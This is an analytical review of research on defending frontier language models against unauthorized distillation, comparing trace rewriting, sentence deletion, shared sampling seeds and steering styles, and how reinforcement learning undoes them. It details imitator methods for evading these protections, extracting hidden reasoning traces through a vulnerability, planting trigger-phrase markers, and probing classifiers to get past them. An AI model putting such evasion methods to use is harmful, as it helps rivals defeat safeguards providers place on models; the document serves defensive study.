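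A cruder cleaning method helped less in this test. Discarding every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script, or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, raised the passive student's score by only 2.6 points, leaving it almost 16 points behind the reweighted student. Libon and colleagues gained more by deleting only the repeated text, perhaps because this kept the useful part of each damaged trace.

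### Does text that helps a reader also teach a student?

Jiang objects to all defences of this kind. A student learns to turn a prompt into a useful response, and a useful response is also what the customer pays for. A change that keeps the answer correct and preserves its meaning should therefore also preserve its training value.

Jiang's tests of simpler defences mostly support this. The table shows each defence at its strongest setting and the harm to users, measured as the share of its own mathematics score that the teacher lost.

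| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher's mathematics score lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| 30% replaced by wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

Each of these defences lowered the mathematics score of the answers users received by a larger percentage than it lowered the student's score. Paraphrasing also broke some of the teacher's code and reduced its programming score by 12%, while the student's fell by about 1%. The wrong answers harmed the student most in conversation, where its rating fell from 8.2 to 7.6 out of 10.

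These results may make the defences look weaker than they are. Jiang compared each student with one trained on unaltered answers, not with the same model before distillation, which was already very capable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.2% on similar problems before distillation. If Jiang's student started near that score, distillation did not improve its mathematics, so a mild defence had no gain to remove.

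Allouah and colleagues tested a weaker student, Llama 3.2 3B, which had much more to gain. It solved 3% of the test problems after training on GSM8K questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on the outputs of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Part of that gain must come from learning to work step by step, which almost any readable solution would teach. On MATH, the same outputs added only one to five points.

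The objection is weakest where human readers and student models use a text differently. A reader wants one right answer and skips whatever doesn't help, while a passive student model trains on every token of thousands of answers. Each of the main 2026 proposals exploits some version of this difference.

### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher finish its trace, then had another model rewrite it. To find a good rewriting instruction, they had a language model propose candidates and scored each by how much accuracy proxy students lost after training on the rewritten traces.

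The best instruction lowered students' accuracy to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. A frontier developer would probably not see this gain. The rewriting model had about 120 billion weights and the teacher had 7 billion, but the developer of the strongest model has no much stronger model to correct its answers.

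Allouah and colleagues examined the training data released with Ma and colleagues' paper and found that rewriting had shrunk the typical GSM8K trace from 240 words to two. Almost 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. Ma and colleagues describe the rewritten reasoning as coherent and faithful to the original, but on this test the method mostly removed the working. The student's collapse resembles the one Jiang saw with bare answers.

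This is an exception to the objection, because a customer who only wants the result can use a two-word answer. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to check the steps, and it would probably do as little to protect code as removing the working did in Jiang's test.

Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive imitators. One paraphrased the traces before training, and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both produced worse students than ordinary training did. These results are less reassuring than they seem, because a two-word trace contains nothing to paraphrase and no steps to weight. An imitator that used another model to rebuild the missing steps, as in trace inversion, would be a tougher test.

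The same rewriting can plant a hidden marker, a trigger phrase with a fixed response, so that the developer can later recognise a student. With markers in 10% of the traces, five questions were enough to identify a Llama student every time, with no false alarms. The marker helps a developer prove that distillation took place but doesn't prevent it.

### Deleting the turning points

Antidistillation sampling is easy to notice, and an imitator who notices it can start cleaning the data. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the smallest change that still makes a reasoning trace less useful for training a student. Their method, TraceGuard, deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alright". Research on reasoning models suggests that such sentences, in which the model changes plan or doubts a step, influence the final answer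 far more than the routine calculations around them.

Deleting sentences from a trace after the teacher has reached its answer leaves the teacher's accuracy on MATH at 66.9%. Deleting up to 50 sentences per trace, about 35% of the text, lowered the Llama student's MATH score from 20.9% to 15.8%. With the same limit, the student's MMLU score fell from 49.2% to 38.2%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's MATH score slightly more, to 14.3%, but at that strength the teacher scored only 46.9%.

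By most measures, the edited traces stayed closer to the originals than traces from antidistillation sampling did. The exception was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It rose from 3.3 to 4.5, so an imitator might still be able to spot the gaps.

Small differences between these defences are weak evidence that one works better than another, because results for the same defence vary between tests. Hartman and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling cut the passive student's score on MATH by about 22%, while Allouah and colleagues found a 41% cut with the same teacher, student and strength setting.

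The main experiments use a passive student. An adaptive one could counter the method by having its own model reread each trace and put a "Wait" back wherever the reasoning changes course. The method also fails if the teacher doesn't use these words, and it offers little protection for finished code, which has no such sentences to delete.

### The same random draw for every account

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the variety of the answers a distiller collects without changing the quality of any single answer. A model's answer depends on the prompt and a random seed, which is normally new for each request. The provider instead groups prompts by meaning and derives the seed from the group and the number of questions the account has asked in that group.

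A customer with one account sees no difference, because each new question still gets a new seed. But if 50 accounts each send their first question about the same topic, all 50 use the same seed and may get nearly the same answer. In the simplest case, where the prompt makes no difference, 50 accounts sending 20,000 requests each would together collect 20,000 distinct outputs instead of a million. The bound on the student's error then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of accounts and $T$ is the number of requests from each. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger.

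The measured effect was more modest. The teacher was a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights, and each training question appeared in ten wordings.

| Test and student | Before | Ordinary sampling | Shared seeds | Share of gain kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
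| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of the gains they would otherwise have made. The programming result is notable because Jiang's defences had little effect on programming. This defence avoids the objection because each answer is as useful to a reader as before, and students learn less only from the collection as a whole.

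Diao and colleagues did not test an adaptive imitator, but they did simulate grouping mistakes by giving prompts from the same group different seeds 30% of the time. They discuss two ways round the defence. An imitator could send all its questions on one topic through one account, or word them so that they fall into different groups. It could also ask more varied questions instead of ten versions of each. The method is meant for campaigns that use thousands of accounts, as those against Claude did, but a company that forwards its own customers' requests collects varied questions anyway.

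A lack of variety may also do little harm to a strong student, since Prasanna and colleagues' Llama model learned about as much mathematics from 1,000 repeated examples as from 16,000 different ones.

### A different style for suspected imitators

Much of the harm from antidistillation sampling falls on paying customers, because it alters their answers too. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) alter answers only for users a detector has flagged. They use steering vectors to push the teacher into one of four styles: thinking aloud in rough notes, making a detour into an irrelevant problem, following a wrong path before correcting itself, or writing in dense jargon. The style varies between requests, even for the same prompt, so that an imitator can't learn to filter out a single pattern.

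Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that altering answers this way consistently reduced what students from several model families learned, while largely preserving correct answers and adding very little computation. They present it as a deterrent that makes data more expensive to collect and clean. An imitator who doesn't notice the change keeps paying for poor training data, whereas a banned imitator would immediately switch to another account.

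Honest users and imitators receive different texts, so the objection about useful text no longer applies. The method then depends on the detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume but don't build. If a detector had flagged the accounts through which Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests, those customers would have received answers full of digressions and false starts.

An imitator might be able to defeat the method by using the research behind it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay build on Lippmann and Yang's finding that much of what small student models gain from distillation comes from copying a consistent style, and that they can learn more from answers in one uniform style than from a stronger model's more complex reasoning. The imitator could therefore have its own model restate every solution it collects in a single plain style before training. If the solutions are correct and complete,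 this might remove most of the defence, and the imitator would not need to know which answers the provider had altered.

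## Reinforcement learning after distillation

Most tests of antidistillation sampling and similar defences measure the student as soon as it finishes learning from the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is too early, because a laboratory that distils a rival's model will usually then train the student with reinforcement learning. In some of their experiments, this training erased the difference between students that had learned from protected answers and those that had learned from unprotected ones.

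DeepSeek trained R1 in three cycles. In each cycle, a model learned from example answers, improved through reinforcement learning and then wrote better examples for the next cycle. An imitator could use a rival model's answers in place of the examples DeepSeek generated itself.

### Why a rare success is enough

Javaheri and colleagues used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The student attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the student learns nothing from that problem.

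A student therefore has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can help it. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the reported figure is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose half of a test's problems are easy and half are hard. These invented figures show the chance of success per attempt on each half:

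| Training | Easy half | Hard half | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Distillation | 40% | 4% | 22% | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 60% | 75% | 100% |

Distillation adds only two points to the student's accuracy here, so a test at that stage would suggest the teacher's answers barely helped. But distillation gives reinforcement learning some correct answers to reward on the hard problems. Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when $k$ was large, but raised accuracy less.

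They offer a partly speculative explanation based on what each method penalises. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers reduces, on average, the first of these two quantities. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for varied answers, reduces the second:

$$D_1=\sum_y p_T(y)\ln\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\qquad D_2=\sum_y p_S(y)\ln\frac{p_S(y)}{p_*(y)}$$

Here $p_T$, $p_S$ and $p_*$ are the probabilities that the teacher, the student and an ideal teacher give to answer $y$. The ideal teacher strongly favours correct answers and gives them equal probability. If a problem has two correct solutions, and both the real and the ideal teacher give each one half the time, a student that gives the first solution 99% of the time has a $D_1$ of 1.61 and a $D_2$ of 0.64. If the student drops the second solution, $D_1$ becomes infinite but $D_2$ rises only to 0.69. Distillation therefore pushes the student to keep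 every method the teacher uses, even those the student carries out badly, while reinforcement learning lets it settle on one that works.

The table shows average scores on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, which is about as hard as MATH500. The teachers were Qwen models already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Student | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Gain from distilling first |
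|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 points |
| Gemma 2B | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |

A lab that wants the best possible model would use both distillation and reinforcement learning. But the Qwen students gained very little from having a teacher, which matters for the first test of a defence.

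### Antidistillation sampling, tested twice

Javaheri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on answers that antidistillation sampling had altered at three strengths, which cut the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment at the two milder strengths with Llama 3.2 3B and a different teacher.

| Training answers | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
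|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher's score cut by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher's score cut by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher's score cut by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

Before reinforcement learning, the two milder settings lowered the Qwen student's score by three and seven points. Afterwards, only the strongest setting still lowered it. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's very poor answers at that setting.

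However, after reinforcement learning, the Qwen student trained on unaltered answers scored only 0.3 points higher than the one trained without a teacher. Distillation had brought no lasting benefit for a defence to take away, so the students would probably have scored about the same however good the defence was.

Llama did gain 3.6 points from its teacher, and in this case the defence worked. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on the mildly altered answers scored 5.6 points below the one trained on unaltered answers and two points below the one with no teacher. Before reinforcement learning, it had trailed the student trained on unaltered answers by only 1.4 points. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student trained on altered answers may simply have had a worse teacher, and they accept that antidistillation sampling can sometimes be effective.

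These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning undoes antidistillation sampling in general. They give better support to the claim that the timing of a test matters, since an early test overstated the defence's effect on Qwen and understated it on Llama. The defence also makes the teacher worse for customers. It did not clearly hurt the Llama student until the teacher had lost 10% of its score, which Javaheri and colleagues consider too much for a commercial model.

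### Summaries and full traces

The second test concerns reasoning summaries. Zhang and colleagues had found that a student trained on reasoning rebuilt from R1's summaries gained about half as much as one trained on the real traces. Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt the reasoning with a simpler method, using a weak helper that needed no special training, and then added reinforcement learning.

The first experiment used an open Qwen model with 14 billion weights as the teacher because its full traces were available for comparison. The student was Llama 3.2 3B. Right after distillation, it averaged 19.8% with full traces and 14.9% with rebuilt ones, so the summaries seemed at first to offer some protection. The next table gives the scores after reinforcement learning.

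| Training text | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen's full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Traces rebuilt from Qwen's summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, second round | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's full traces | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 mini's full traces | 47.2% | 21.9% | 17.2% |

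After one round of distillation and reinforcement learning, models trained on the rebuilt traces did as well on Minerva and MATH500 as models trained on the full ones. On the easier GSM8K, they scored 12 points lower, and lower than a model trained without a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues mainly compare results on the harder tests, arguing that imitators target problems their own models can't solve. A second round, on harder questions, restored the GSM8K score but opened a gap of about two points on the other two tests. The gap on MATH500 could be chance, since the standard error is about 1.8 points with 500 problems and scores near 20%.

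A control experiment supports the claim that the summaries leaked the skill. When the weak helper wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, training on those solutions brought no lasting gain.

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test on commercial models. They obtained full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini through a vulnerability that they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students trained on rebuilt traces again performed about as well as those trained on full ones. Google had already closed the vulnerability, so there was no full-trace baseline for Gemini Flash 3.6. The conclusion that its summaries leak as much is therefore inferred from the other models.

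Two features of this test limit what we can conclude from it about frontier models. First, the hidden traces were very short. Claude's typical trace on these questions had 175 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated about 2,500 for GPT-5.4 mini on their questions. A summary of a 175-token trace can include nearly everything in it. In one example from the paper, a problem about counting the orders in which someone could eat seven pieces of fruit, Claude's summary contains the complete calculation.

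Second, the commercial teachers were no better for this student than the open Qwen model, so an imitator could have used Qwen instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether summaries would leak capabilities that only the stronger teacher has, which are what a developer most wants to protect.

### OpenAI's opposite result in security

OpenAI found that exact traces kept an advantage over summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 reports the scores on two security tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. OpenAI was therefore testing attack skills, although the training data came from programming and defensive work.

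| Test | Stage | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After RL | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the result on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning was reversed: summaries led to a score of 18.0% and exact traces to 13.6%. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted at higher budgets. Exact traces may have taught the student to use long attempts well, which doesn't help when attempts must be short.

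OpenAI's students learned directly from summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues' students learned from reasoning rebuilt from summaries. When Javaheri and colleagues trained a student directly on summaries, it too ended up no better than one with no teacher. Both experiments therefore found that exact traces beat plain summaries after reinforcement learning. The results would conflict only if rebuilt traces also fell short on security tasks, which OpenAI has not reported testing.

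The same caution applies to a test by Anthropic. According to 许, students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summarised traces. The difference is substantial for ordinary programming, but 许 does not mention rebuilt traces or reinforcement learning.

There are other reasons why the results might differ:

- **Task.** A short mathematics solution has few steps to lose. An attempt to exploit a browser can involve hundreds of decisions, and a summary may leave out the failed attempts that explain why the final one worked.
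- **Student.** Javaheri and colleagues used a 3B model that could solve few of the problems at first. News reports of OpenAI's study don't give the student's size, only that both versions started from the same model. A more capable student might need less help from the trace, or might be better able to use its details.
- **Amount of training.** OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light. It narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8 but widened the one on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8, so it is hard to guess what a longer run would do.

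To settle the question, a laboratory could take one strong model and make five copies. One would have no teacher, and the others would learn from exact traces, summaries, rebuilt traces and the traces of the best open model. All five would then train on the same security problems with reinforcement learning, and the researchers would test them at regular intervals. Let $C_{\text{exact}}(s)$ be the computing power that the copy trained on exact traces needs to reach score $s$, and $C_{\text{rebuilt}}(s)$ the same for rebuilt traces. Hiding the traces then costs the imitator

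$$C_{\text{rebuilt}}(s)-C_{\text{exact}}(s)$$

If one copy reached 36% after 1,000 hours on a cluster and the other after 3,000, hiding the traces would have delayed the imitator by 2,000 hours. If the second copy never reached 36%, hiding them would have prevented the imitator from reaching that level. OpenAI is well placed to run this experiment because it has its own models' exact traces, and it says it will test other student models and training methods.

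### When there is nothing to reward

Javaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning after distillation only on students with at most three billion weights, and all their tests were in mathematics. They expect their conclusions to extend to larger models and to long programming tasks, where summaries and intermediate outputs also reveal a lot. This is plausible, since large laboratories already combine the two kinds of training, but nobody has shown that the gap between training on protected and unprotected data closes at that scale.

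Their argument depends on the student solving a problem at least occasionally. If the student succeeds in 4% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 28% of the time, so learning starts quickly. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success, and the laboratory still pays to run the others. A student that never succeeds gets no signal, however long it trains. Javaheri and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to extend the summary test to Gemma 2B and Falcon3 3B. The models performed so poorly before reinforcement learning that the researchers concluded the method needs some minimum level of ability.

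A defence could therefore survive reinforcement learning if it kept the student's success rate on the hardest problems near zero. It would not need to lower the student's average score much, so accuracy measured right after distillation might not show the effect at all. Pass@k at a high $k$ would be a better early test.

The argument is also weaker for work such as planning research, where an expert or another model has to judge each attempt. If the grader makes mistakes, the student learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, and further training may increase the student's errors instead of correcting them. The quality of the teacher's examples then matters more, and so does any damage a defence has done to them.

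But imitators can also have the teacher do the grading, as Zhipu did with Claude Opus 4.6, so a restriction that blocks solutions but permits grading would not prevent this. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's revised usage policy, in force since 20 November, forbids using its models to grade, rank or select data for building a competing model. The ban is contractual, so a determined imitator could ignore it.

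### Why restrict only one subject?

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that defences that act on individual answers in every subject probably can't stop distillation. If an answer keeps the information a customer needs, an imitator can use it to rebuild something good enough for reinforcement learning to improve. If the provider removes that information, customers will go to a competitor. Summaries still have other uses, such as hiding passwords.

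They make an exception for restrictions on a single subject. Refusing cybersecurity requests affects relatively few customers, and a solution can't be rebuilt from a refusal. Their evidence is Fable 5's cybersecurity restriction, which Zhipu failed to get past. The argument about the effect on users is sensible, but none of their experiments tests a task restriction.

Their own argument also applies to restricting a frontier model's outputs on certain tasks. Suppose a student model can break into a test system once in 10,000 attempts, and training on the frontier model's permitted programming answers raises this to once in 50. The student would still look almost useless at hacking, so the restriction would seem to have worked. But reinforcement learning would then get 200 times as many successes from the same number of attempts. Capture-the-flag challenges like Zhipu's would automatically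 check whether each attempt succeeded.

This worry is more than theoretical, because OpenAI's students learned from programming and defensive work and then scored up to 36.0% on exploiting software. However, we can't tell how much the permitted work contributed without the score of a student given the same reinforcement learning but no teacher.

Cybersecurity may therefore be one of the subjects where restricting outputs protects least against a laboratory that can afford reinforcement learning. Restricting advice about which AI research to pursue might work better than restricting low-level code for AI chips, because such advice is hard to check automatically, so a student model can't easily practise giving it.

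### Single answers and patterns across requests

Javaheri and colleagues think the most promising defences analyse many related requests together, because a single request rarely reveals an imitator. Suppose some feature of wording occurs in 2% of honest requests and 4% of an imitator's. The provider could learn almost nothing from one request. But in 5,000 requests, the feature would appear about 100 times, give or take 10, if the requests were honest, and about 200 times if they came from an imitator, so the provider could easily tell the two apart.

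This works only if the provider knows that the 5,000 requests belong together, which can be hard to tell. In the OpenAI campaign of July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July to try to extract reasoning, according to 日本時事新聞. That is about four each, too few to stand out by volume. The student models in Javaheri et al. learned from roughly 8,000 questions, which 4,000 users could cover with two requests each.

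Providers therefore link accounts through other evidence, such as payment details or shared infrastructure. Javaheri and colleagues believe that existing defences of this kind probably detect campaigns only in hindsight. That is a little too pessimistic, because Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were far more than the experiments needed. To deny an imitator a useful training set for a narrow skill, a provider has to detect the campaign within the first few thousand answers. Once the imitator has those answers, it can continue with reinforcement learning without access to the teacher.

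OpenAI now acts against groups of accounts, thousands to tens of thousands a week, and shares signs of distillation campaigns with other providers. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford doubts that any company can solve the problem this way alone, because proxy services profit from replacing each banned account. Honest customers of those services could lose access along with those copying the model, and OpenAI has not published how often it blocks legitimate requests.

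Unlike altering answers, examining requests together lets customers outside a suspected group use the model at full strength. It can also catch attacks that copy few or no answers, such as using the model as a grader or probing a classifier thousands of times to find a way past it. A provider could combine it with a task restriction by answering ordinary security questions and refusing only when a group of linked accounts asks for thousands of worked solutions.
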